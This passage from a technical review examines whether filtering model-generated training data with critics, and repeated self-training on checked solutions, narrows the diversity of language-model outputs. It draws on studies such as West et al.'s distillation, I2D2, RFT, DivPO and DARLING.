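West and colleagues worried that the critic might keep only similar, "safe" statements. They found that the share of dissimilar statements rose from 68% to 80% after filtering, which they called surprising. The share rose because the critic removed 62% of all statements but only 54% of the dissimilar ones, whose number fell from 4.38 million to 2.00 million. The filtered corpus was less repetitive for its size, but it gave a student model fewer than half as many dissimilar statements to learn from.

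They conjecture that GPT-3 falls back on common sentence forms when it writes something inconsistent. A critic could learn to recognise these forms, and removing them would improve both quality and diversity, much as removing one dominant bad reply raises entropy.

But the share could also have risen without any such pattern. The test compares a statement only with others for the same event and relation, so removing some leaves fewer that the rest could resemble. Suppose an event has six inferences for one relation, of which three are distinct and three are near-copies of one another. The three distinct ones and one of the near-copies count as dissimilar, or 67% of the total. If each inference has a 38% chance of surviving, whatever its content, an average of 2.3 survive, 1.9 of them dissimilar. The share rises to 83%, slightly more than with the real critic.

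The critic's deletions were less random than that, because it rejected some events as a whole, which removes all their inferences at once and leaves the share among the other events unchanged. The right baseline is therefore probably between 68% and the low or mid 80s, so the observed 80% is compatible with a critic that increased variety, reduced it or had no effect. Scoring a random sample of 2.5 million statements the same way would settle the question, but West and colleagues report no such control.

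The test also misses repetition across events. If "X feels happy" follows ten thousand events, it can count as dissimilar every time. GPT-3 used only about 2,000 different reactions in about a million statements on how X feels after an event, while people used about 12,000 in 62,000 statements. The researchers gave the GPT-3 counts only for the unfiltered corpus, so the critic's effect on them is unknown.

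They also didn't measure the diversity of the students' outputs. A student trained on varied statements can still produce mostly a few stock answers, and the acceptance rates wouldn't show this.

### Later corpora

*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same design to a different kind of statement. ChatGPT replaced part of an event with a more abstract concept, such as "bar" with "social gathering place". Llama 2 then replaced that concept with a new example, such as "beer festival". Two existing models served as critics, one for abstractions and one for examples. Each generator wrote 6.18 million outputs, many of them repeated. The percentages in brackets are distinct outputs as a share of all outputs that passed.

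| Critic threshold | Abstractions accepted by experts | Distinct abstractions | Examples accepted by experts | Distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 853,500 (13.8%) | 77.9% | 676,700 (10.9%) |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 498,400 (12.5%) | 84.4% | 512,700 (12.3%) |
| 0.7 | 93.5% | 382,200 (11.7%) | 89.1% | 455,900 (14.7%) |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 219,400 (10.3%) | 94.5% | 382,100 (17.3%) |

The distinct share fell for abstractions and rose for examples, although the two filters were about equally strict. The fall is more informative because random deletion tends to raise the distinct share, since a concept that appears many times usually survives the loss of some copies. The critic must therefore have rejected rare abstractions more often than common ones. The rare ones may have been wrong more often or only unfamiliar to the critic. About three quarters of the distinct abstractions disappeared,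 though experts had accepted 82.6% of the unfiltered output.

The rise in the distinct share of examples is hard to interpret because random deletion would also have raised it. If every example had originally appeared nine times, which is close to the actual average, random deletion would have raised the share to about 30%. If a few examples made up most of the repeats, the increase would have been much smaller.

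A critic can also filter out repetition directly. Jung, West and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization*, trained a student to paraphrase using sentence pairs written by two small models, GPT-2 XL for general text and BioGPT for biomedical text. One filter checked that the two sentences in a pair had the same meaning, and another checked that their wording differed. A third grouped pairs with the same meaning and kept only one from each group. The resulting corpus had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than a corpus of ChatGPT paraphrases. The two corpora also differed in their generators and source texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the third filter's effect. Raters gave the student good marks for departing from the original wording, but a model can depart from it by making the same few changes to every sentence.

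### Distilling reasoning

Distillation through a critic is now a standard way to train small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a teacher model solves a set of problems, a checker discards solutions with wrong answers, and a student model learns from the rest. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 solutions this way when it built its R1 model.

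The critic sometimes adds little to distillation. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, students trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained only on the correct ones. The researchers conclude that students mainly learn how to organise a long solution, which a wrong solution can demonstrate almost as well. The wrong solutions probably also came mostly from harder problems, and practice on those could have made up for some of the errors.

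*In Good GRACEs* (2025), a study of how to choose a teacher, found that students did worse when incorrect responses were removed from the training data.

Other tasks have given the opposite result. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that filtering raised accuracy on two sets of questions about images, from 72.2% to 73.0% on one and from 58.8% to 63.3% on the other. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the unfiltered student had learned to refer to the "ground truth" in its reasoning, which it did in 33.9% of cases. The phrase meant the correct diagnosis, which a model facing a new patient would not have. Even in the 1,322 cases where the unfiltered student's reasoning contained no such phrase, the filtered student was right 21.9% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the teacher.

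A critic seems most useful when it removes something the student would otherwise copy, such as a false statement or a telltale phrase. It seems less useful for removing an arithmetic slip in one solution, because the same sum will rarely come up again.

These experiments measured accuracy, and the literature still appears to lack a direct comparison of how varied the outputs of filtered and unfiltered students are. The two closest recent papers address only parts of this question. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that model-written training data was less varied than human data, scoring 79.6 against 89.2 on a measure of wording, but it used no critic. *SPARQ* (2025) compared filters for synthetic reasoning problems and found that selecting for quality helped students on familiar kinds of problem, while selecting for diversity helped them on unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar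 problems can therefore miss the harm done by narrow training data.

### One pass or several

West and colleagues trained every student directly on GPT-3's text, so no student's mistakes or tendencies entered another's training data. Their results are good evidence about a single filtering pass, at least for quality, but they can't show what would happen if a student generated the next corpus. The same threshold filter would remove nothing from an ideal student's output, but the best real student still gave unacceptable answers about an eighth of the time. The critic had also learned from GPT-3's mistakes, so it might miss those of a different model.

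Wang and colleagues ran CANDLE a second time, feeding 10,000 of the new examples back in as events. Compared with the first run, 58% of the abstractions and 44% of the examples were new, and experts accepted more of them. But ChatGPT and Llama 2 generated the data in both runs without retraining in between, so the second run extended the corpus without testing the effect of repeated training.

*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) did without a large teacher model. GPT-2 XL wrote general statements such as "birds can fly", under rules that kept them short. A critic trained on about 12,000 human judgements selected the best statements, and GPT-2 XL trained on those before writing more. Before filtering by the critic, 45% of the original model's statements were accurate, compared with 58% after one round of retraining and 62% after two. The researchers expected further rounds to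 bring smaller gains but lacked the computing power to try them.

The diversity estimate used a method that ecologists use to count animals. It compared two random samples, each 30% of the statements, and counted how many statements in the second closely matched one in the first. Few matches imply a large population of different statements. By this estimate, more strictly filtered versions of the corpus had more distinct statements per concept. A subset can't contain more distinct statements than the whole, so the increase must come from error in the estimate or from concepts dropping out of the average. The estimates describe the finished corpus rather than the model after each round, so they don't show whether GPT-2 XL began to repeat itself as its accuracy rose.

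*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a reason to expect that distilling through a critic might reduce diversity. In the method it analyses, a model learns from its own attempts, guided by a copy of itself that has seen one of its correct answers. That answer is usually a common one, so training makes common solutions more frequent at the expense of rarer correct ones.

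## Repeated self-training of large language models

I2D2 ran for only two rounds, with a critic trained on human judgements that sometimes erred. Mathematics and programming problems allow longer and cleaner experiments, because software can compare an answer with the known one or run code against tests. Researchers can have a language model attempt thousands of problems, train it only on its correct solutions and repeat the process. In most such experiments, accuracy rose for a few rounds while the solutions became more alike. Outputs also become more alike when a model is trained repeatedly on its own outputs without a critic, so filtering can't be the only cause.

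### Training on checked solutions

Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, an early version of this loop, in 2022. A model writes out its reasoning for each problem, the researchers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer, and the model trains on it before the next round. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues described a simpler procedure, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples many independent solutions to each problem and trains the model on the correct ones. ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues published the same year, applies a similar answer check over several rounds and is related to the translation method ReST. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata write in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) that RFT is now widespread, including as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

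The methods differ partly in which model each round starts from. *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that some implementations of STaR and ReST-EM return to the original model each time and train it on the newest solutions, while others continue from the latest model. Online RFT also shortens the rounds, so the solutions always come from a nearly current model.

All of these methods use a threshold filter with only two scores, right and wrong, so some of the diversity they remove is just variety among wrong answers. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters can give a wide variety of wrong answers even to problems it rarely gets wrong.

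### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k approximates coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at least occasionally. Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, and after training it solves five of them 90% of the time and the other five never. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, but its coverage falls from 100% to 50%.

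| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better for a user who asks once, but the original is already slightly better for a user who can ask twice and check the answers.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the correct ones (c), and compute the share of all groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, write this as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, 66 of the 120 pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.45.

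Pass@k has two weaknesses as a measure of diversity. A model that solves every problem by the same method gets a perfect score, and a model given many attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for bad reasoning by reading the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the coverage on that test, though they could matter more on harder ones.

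### Accuracy and diversity over several rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) put three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through several rounds of self-training. Each model was first trained on the solutions supplied with a dataset. In every later round, it generated 50 solutions per problem and was trained on the correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best round raised accuracy from 41.6% to 53.9% for Llama 2, from 61.8% to 68.9% for Mistral, and from 66.4% to 69.1% for Llama 3. Gains generally levelled off or reversed after four or five rounds.

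Mistral's solutions became less diverse in wording, meaning and equations. The decline also appeared among correct solutions, so removing errors can't explain all of it. Wu and colleagues saw the same trend with preference training, which uses pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

A further experiment checked whether later rounds of training had taught Mistral to solve new problems. It used the test problems that a later model got right and the first-round model got wrong when each gave its single most likely answer. When the first-round model had up to 64 attempts at each of these problems, it solved nearly all of them. Later training had therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The experiment is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because the problems a later model solves are probably the easier ones among those the first-round model missed.

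Zeng and colleagues ran online RFT for nine rounds, with Mistral generating 32 solutions per problem. The table shows results on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The last column gives the percentage of problems for which 32 attempts included at least four different correct solutions.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Four different correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
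| ReST-EM | 22.8 | 60.0 | 33.6 |
| Iterative RFT | 24.2 | 63.4 | 38.2 |
| Online RFT | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Online RFT with a second critic | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |

Accuracy rose clearly, but coverage barely changed. The largest drop in coverage was 3.6 points, for online RFT. That drop could be chance, because the scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests the test had 500 problems. More problems had several correct solutions after self-training than before.

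Even so, the proportion of distinct equations among correct solutions fell sharply under online RFT. A model can lose most of its methods for solving a problem and still solve it, so the variety of solutions may fall before pass@k does, or without any drop in pass@k.

The second critic scored the individual steps of each solution, and using it preserved the variety of equations. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the answer favours uniform reasoning, while judging the steps selects a wider range of good solutions. But their rule added the two critics' scores, so a solution with a wrong answer could pass if its steps scored well. This looser rule may explain part of the extra variety.

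### The same loop without a critic

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, ran a similar loop without a filter. They trained a very small language model on 10,000 logical expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". They then had it write 10,000 more, trained a new model on the results, and continued for 50 generations.

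Correctness rose without any critic. About 20% of the first model's expressions were not true, but by the sixth generation all of them were true. Diversity collapsed, however. The sample contained about 400 different expressions by generation 15, fewer than ten by generation 21, and only one by generation 39.

The loop amplified whatever was already common, regardless of whether it was true. When Briesch and colleagues started with only false expressions, the loop moved towards all false ones. When they started with an even mixture, different runs drifted in different directions.

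One likely cause is the sampling temperature. Each model generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpened its distribution, and the next model learned the sharpened distribution and sharpened it again. If each new model matched the distribution of its training data exactly, ten rounds would be equivalent to sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.8^10, or about 0.11.

Wu and colleagues sampled at 0.75 in every round, so the same effect, rather than the filter, could have caused some of the narrowing they observed. Zeng and colleagues sampled at 1.0, which avoids this problem, and the variety of equations still fell.

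Including original data slowed the loss of diversity in the unfiltered loop. Diversity fell by 30% over 50 generations when each training set combined equal parts of the original data and every earlier generation's output. It fell by about 11% when the dataset kept growing and a quarter of each addition was new data from the original source. Filtered loops often lack this protection because they train only on the model's latest solutions.

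These results come from a model with about 10 million parameters, mostly from single runs, and each generation was trained from scratch. They show that a critic isn't necessary for collapse, but they can't show how much a large model would narrow in five rounds of fine-tuning. Measuring that would require an unfiltered control in the mathematics experiments, trained on as many solutions per problem as the filtered student.

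### Other causes of narrowing

If a student model learned the filtered distribution exactly from unlimited samples, an answer checker would act like any other threshold filter and leave the correct solutions to each problem in their original proportions. Pass@k would rise to 100% for every training problem that the model could already solve at least occasionally. Any drop in coverage in practice must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal.

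When a model trains on only a few solutions per problem, chance alone can remove most of the variety in its methods. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, so that two random solutions differ in method half the time. If a student trains on n correct solutions in each round and reproduces their mix of methods exactly, the chance that two solutions differ in method shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round. Over five rounds, it falls from 50% to 43% with 32 solutions and to 12% with four. Hard problems are the most affected because they yield the fewest correct solutions.

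The filter itself causes the tilt towards easy problems, which can be extreme. Gurung and colleagues built a training set of 1,833 programming problems that their model, Qwen3-4B, had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Four new attempts at each problem yielded a correct program for only 42 of them, and the other 98% contributed nothing. Making 64 attempts at a higher temperature produced correct programs for only 379. Zeng and colleagues limit the credit each problem can receive, so that easy ones don't supply most of the accepted solutions.

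Wu and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this imbalance when they trained models on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. The relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened with further rounds. Preference training improved overall accuracy, but most of the gain came from the easier problems.

Repeated fitting can reduce coverage even when every example is correct and no critic has filtered them. Nguyen and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which a model must follow a path through a network to a target. The path splits in two at the start, and nothing indicates which branch is right. One group of models learned solutions written from start to target, and another learned the same solutions written backwards, which removes the need to choose a branch.

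With the backwards solutions, pass@k quickly approached 100% and stayed there. With the forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising throughout training, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. The models became confident about their choice of branch whether or not it was correct, so further attempts tended to repeat the same mistake.

How the solutions were distributed across problems also mattered. In a second experiment, half of the GSM8K solutions were in ordinary language and half were Python programs. Pass@k for large k eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but fell only a little when each came with both. Filtered self-training can easily leave a problem with only one kind of solution, because a hard problem may have only one accepted solution.

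Other evidence also suggests that the later stages of training reduce variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that blending the parameters of an early and a late version of a model raised both pass@1 and pass@k, apparently because the early version retained useful variety that further training had suppressed.

Gurung and colleagues ran the closest test of the filter itself. They used two methods to generate deliberately different approaches to each problem, and generated solutions based on those approaches. For each method, they trained one student on the correct solutions and another on the incorrect ones. On hard problems from other benchmarks, the students trained on correct solutions reached a pass@64 of 15.5% and 17.5%, compared with 12.8% and 14.8% for those trained on incorrect solutions. Filtering for correctness therefore didn't reduce coverage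 when the candidates were already varied.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning often uses the same answer checkers as filtered fine-tuning, but it also makes wrong answers less likely instead of ignoring them. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts per problem. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

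Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But they found that distillation from a stronger teacher can let a student model solve problems it couldn't before.

Other researchers dispute the general claim. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base version if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. Gurung and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer training partly expanded the range of solvable problems, and their own results also show gains at 64 attempts. The table gives percentages for problems that the original Qwen3-4B had rarely or never solved, drawn from the training benchmark's test set and two other benchmarks.

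| Training | Pass@1, same benchmark | Pass@64, same benchmark | Pass@1, other benchmarks | Pass@64, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 21.9 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| RFT, 4 attempts per problem | 0.7 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| RFT, 64 attempts per problem | 1.0 | 21.5 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| RFT with 4 attempts, then reinforcement learning | 5.5 | 36.6 | 0.7 | 10.9 |

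One round of ordinary RFT barely changed accuracy or coverage on these problems. Reinforcement learning more than doubled pass@64 on the other benchmarks, so a decline in coverage isn't inevitable. The method in this experiment gives extra weight to successes on problems the model seldom solves, which may explain part of the difference from Yue and colleagues' results. The choice of problems also matters, because a test made up of the original model's failures leaves plenty of room for improvement and can't reveal losses on problems that model used to solve. Sixty-four attempts may also be too few for the base model to catch up.

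Reinforcement learning can also preserve diversity when it does little to improve accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity of meaning on average, compared with 38% and 34% for two versions that first trained on examples. But the versions trained only by reinforcement learning solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, about as many as the base model's 56%. The more diverse of the two versions that first trained on examples solved 93%. Without a comparison at equal accuracy, the result is weak evidence about which method reduces diversity less.

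### Exact checkers and fallible critics

An exact checker makes the cause of narrowing easier to identify. It accepts every correct solution, so any loss of variety among correct solutions must come from sampling, the mix of problems or the training itself. With a fallible critic, the loss might also come from the critic's errors or biases. Experiments with exact checkers therefore give a rough estimate of the narrowing to expect even from a perfect critic.

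In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that judge their own answers. They measured the critic's usefulness by how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. For Qwen 1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, this advantage fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K. Larger models lost it about as quickly as smaller ones.

Over those rounds, the smallest model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recognise correct answers that it rarely gave, so it discarded them and settled on common wrong ones. An exact checker would have kept the correct answers. However, the sampling temperature of 0.7 would have narrowed the outputs even with a perfect critic.

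Self-judgement can fail on tasks where checking should be easy. A short program can verify a completed sudoku, but only the largest Qwen 2 model benefited from judging its own solutions to small sudoku puzzles. Selecting the answers it approved raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% of the puzzles and gained nothing from selection. On trivia questions, selection added less than one percentage point at any model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

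A critic can also lose its ability to distinguish between candidates as the student changes. *No Model Required* (2026) tested scores based on a language model's uncertainty about each token. The typical spread of one such score fell from 4.40 across the initial documents to between 0.40 and 0.49 after a single round of fine-tuning, so a filter using that score would have had little basis for choosing between documents. *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* tries to avoid stagnation by training the model as critic and generator together, and reports improvement at both tasks.

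Creative work has no exact checkers, so the critic's preferences matter more there. Gurung and colleagues included one creative task, in which Qwen3-4B planned about the next 200 words of a story. Each plan was scored by how much it improved a language model's predictions of the real next passage. This is an imperfect measure of quality, because a good plan that departs from the author's choice can score badly.

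They trained a student on the original model's highest-scoring plans. With 32 plans per passage, the student wrote at least one good plan for 2.08% of passages and the original model did so for 1.97%, so filtering hardly changed coverage. They then had each model repeatedly combine its plans into new ones and counted the passages with at least one plan that met a lower threshold. That share rose from 11.6% to 22.3% for the original model, but only from 10.7% to 18.1% for the student. The student's plans may have been too similar for combining them to help much, though the student could also have become worse at combining them.

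## Experiments that change the selection rule to preserve novelty

Critics that score candidates one at a time can't detect repetition across candidates, so researchers have tried selection rules that also depend on how much a candidate differs from the others, as some of the dialogue filters did. Their experiments usually include a comparison model trained for quality alone, which provides some of the most direct evidence on narrowing.

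### Rejecting repetition

The simplest rule rejects near-duplicates before training. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which GPT-3 wrote new instructions for training language models, added an instruction to its collection only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

Suppose the collection contains "Write a joke about a cat". The rule rejects "Write a joke about a dog", which shares five of its six words and scores 0.83. It accepts "Say something funny involving kittens", which scores zero, although the request is nearly the same. The rule takes little compute and prevents obvious copying, but it protects variety in wording more than in content.

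Duplicate rejection also can't detect a document that repeats itself. *No Model Required* tests a filter meant to detect such documents by estimating their entropy per word. For each word, a program finds the shortest run of words starting there that hasn't appeared earlier in the document. In "the cat sat the cat ran", the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The estimate is n log₂ n divided by the sum of these lengths, where n is the number of words. For this example it is 1.72 bits per word, compared with 2.58 for six different words.

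In the experiment, Llama 3.1 wrote 80 documents per round and trained on 40 of them, for six rounds. One version kept the 40 with the highest estimates and another kept 40 at random. By the end, the filtered version's documents had 42% more distinct three-word sequences than the random version's, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition. The filter slowed the decline in bits per word but didn't stop it. The documents selected for the first round of training averaged 3.98, while the final documents averaged 1.43 with the filter and 0.79 without it.

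The filter didn't seem to let in worse text. A language model acting as judge rated the filtered version's documents slightly higher for coherence (2.35 against 2.20 out of 5) and for following instructions (3.23 against 3.00). But the gain in novelty was limited to wording, as a measure based on meaning barely differed between the versions. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning also barely differed.

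The experiment didn't include a quality critic, but the paper cites earlier work in which a filter for grammatical acceptability made diversity fall faster. The paper suggests that such filters keep conventional text and discard inventive text.

### A worked example

Most of the newer rules combine a quality score with a difference score. For example, if a model writes four stories about a lighthouse keeper, each story's difference score could be its average distance in meaning from the other three.

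| Story | Quality (0–10) | Difference (0–1) | Quality × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: common plot, well written | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| B: less common plot, well written | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| C: rare plot, clumsily written | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| D: same plot as A, badly written | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Selecting for quality alone keeps story A, and selecting for difference alone keeps story C. Choosing the most different story with a quality of at least 7 keeps story B, as does choosing the story with the highest product of quality and difference.

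The last two rules can still select different stories. If there is room for two, multiplication selects B and C, which have the highest products and an average quality of 6.5. A minimum quality of 7 selects A and B, with an average of 8.5. The results differ because multiplication, unlike a minimum score, lets a large difference make up for poor writing.

### Choosing the rarest good candidate

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use a quality cut-off of this kind. Their method, DivPO, builds on preference training, which makes a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one. It works as follows:

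1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a critic scores them.
2. A program forms a good group and a poor group from the responses nearest the top and bottom of the range of scores.
3. It chooses the most unusual response in the good group and rejects the least unusual one in the poor group.
4. The model trains on this pair.

The width of each group is adjustable. At a width of 30%, the good group in the lighthouse example starts at a quality of 7.2 and contains A and B, while the poor group contains only D. With the same difference scores, DivPO chooses B over D, whereas ordinary preference training would choose A over D. The cut-off depends on the pool, so the best story would still be in the good group even if all four were bad.

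Lanchantin and colleagues tried several ways to measure how unusual a response was, including the probability the model assigned to it and the frequency of its words. In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The critic checked only the format. The unique share in the table is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages.

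| Training | Valid outputs | Unique share | Different first names in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,390 |
| Fine-tuning on valid outputs | 99.6% | 17.4% | about 2,210 |
| Online preference training, format only | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 1,160 |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,190 |

Fine-tuning on valid outputs is ordinary critic filtering with a threshold. In the same number of attempts, the filtered student gave more distinct names than the original model. A smaller share of its valid outputs were unique, but this is poor evidence of narrowing, because a larger sample of valid outputs tends to contain more repeats. Online preference training, which draws new examples from the model as it changes, reduced both the number of distinct names and the unique share.

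DivPO produced far more variety than any of these, including about 4,500 different cities. But a critic that checks only the format would accept a city that doesn't exist.

A second test used a reward model as the critic. For each story title, the generator produced 100 candidate lists of five words that could appear in the story. DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than those from ordinary preference training, but scored 6.4% lower on quality. The untrained Llama 3.1 then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list.

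| Source of the word lists | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| Fine-tuned on the best of 100 lists | 704.4 | 0.1633 |
| Preference training, best against worst | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% groups | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 30% groups | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, 50% groups | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

Best-of-100 selection raised the quality score slightly and reduced vocabulary by 8%. This is more convincing evidence that critic filtering narrows a model's output, but there was no student model fine-tuned on random lists for comparison, so some of the loss could come from fine-tuning itself.

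Most of DivPO's extra variety in the full stories came with a loss of quality. Interpolating between its settings gives about 771 different words at the untrained model's quality score, about 1% more than that model, and about 720 at the best-of-100 student's score, about 2% more than that student. DivPO did better on the word lists, where it was at least as diverse as the alternatives at every quality level, even when the researchers varied the untrained model's temperature. In both cases, a reward model scored quality, not people.

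A response may be unusual because it is bad. *DIVE* (2025), which applies a similar idea to repeated self-training, first discards responses that are far in meaning from all the others, then selects for the greatest difference among the rest. This should exclude nonsense, but it could also exclude a very good story unlike anything else in the pool.

### Weighting unusual examples

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep typical examples in the data but give them less influence. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, they use stories from a Reddit forum where several people respond to the same prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. Each training pair contains a more popular and a less popular story. They multiply the pair's effect on the model by how unusual the more popular story is.

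A program calculates this weight by measuring each story's average distance from the others in meaning, style or both. It rescales the results so that the most typical story has a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1. In the lighthouse example, A and D would have a weight of 0, B would have 1.33 and C would have 2.67. The model would learn nothing from a pair in which A was the more popular story, even though A is the best of the four.

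This probably explains why quality fell below that of ordinary preference training when Chung and colleagues allowed at most four stories per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 removed the loss in quality but gave up some of the diversity. At least half of the prompts in the full dataset had only two stories, which are always equally far from each other, so the weighting had no effect on those prompts.

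Ordinary preference training, which selects for popularity alone, raised the quality score and either reduced diversity or left it about the same. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the weighting made texts 23% more diverse and lowered the quality score by 5%. The score came from a model trained to predict votes, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.51 with the actual votes.

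Chung and colleagues also compared two models by having five of the paper's authors read summaries of four stories from each, without knowing which model had written which stories.

| Comparison | More diverse set | Set with the best story | Agreement on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted against ordinary preference training | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% | 0.12 |
| Weighted against GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% | 0.95 |

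An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The evaluators could easily see the large difference from GPT-4o, but they barely agreed on the smaller difference between the two training methods. Automatic difference scores therefore seem to match human judgement when the gap is wide, but readers may struggle to notice a modest gain.

Quality was judged by asking which set contained the best story. This favors a more varied set, which has more chances to include something a reader likes, and it doesn't show whether the set's worst stories had become worse. One of the weighted model's four responses to a prompt about a teleporter that carries a risk of demonic possession was certainly different but hardly answered the prompt. It was about a man on holiday in Maui who is getting used to a new body and misses his youth.

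### Rewarding quality and difference during reinforcement learning

DivPO changes which examples a model learns from, and the weighting method changes how much it learns from each. A similar rule can instead change the reward in reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that score above their group's average. If quality is the only reward in the lighthouse example, A and B score above average and C and D score below it. If the reward is quality times difference, the average is 3.4, and the stories differ from it by +0.2 for A, +1.4 for B, +0.6 for C and −2.2 for D. Training would then encourage C, the clumsy story, and would do so more strongly than it encourages A, the best-written one.

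*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this product in a method called DARLING. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a classifier judges which of them mean the same thing. A response's difference score is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. In the paper's example of four jokes about programming, the two that rely on the double meaning of "bug" each score 2/3, and the other two each score 1.

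DARLING also omits the usual step of dividing the rewards in each group by their spread, which magnifies small, noisy differences. The fairest quality-only comparison omits this step too. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with win rates given as percentages and judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | Distinct answers | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
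| No further training | 5.28 | 31.9 | 7.1 |
| Quality only, usual method | 2.08 | 48.7 | 61.1 |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6 | 68.1 |
| Quality × different wording | 3.59 | 53.8 | 71.9 |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | 5.49 | 55.2 | 68.8 |

Training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, and DARLING prevented this loss. Li and colleagues also report that DARLING improved quality, but much of that improvement came from leaving out the rescaling step. On creative writing, the comparable quality-only model scored 68.1, against 68.8 for DARLING. In a separate comparison across several sampling temperatures, DARLING gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than the usual quality-only method.

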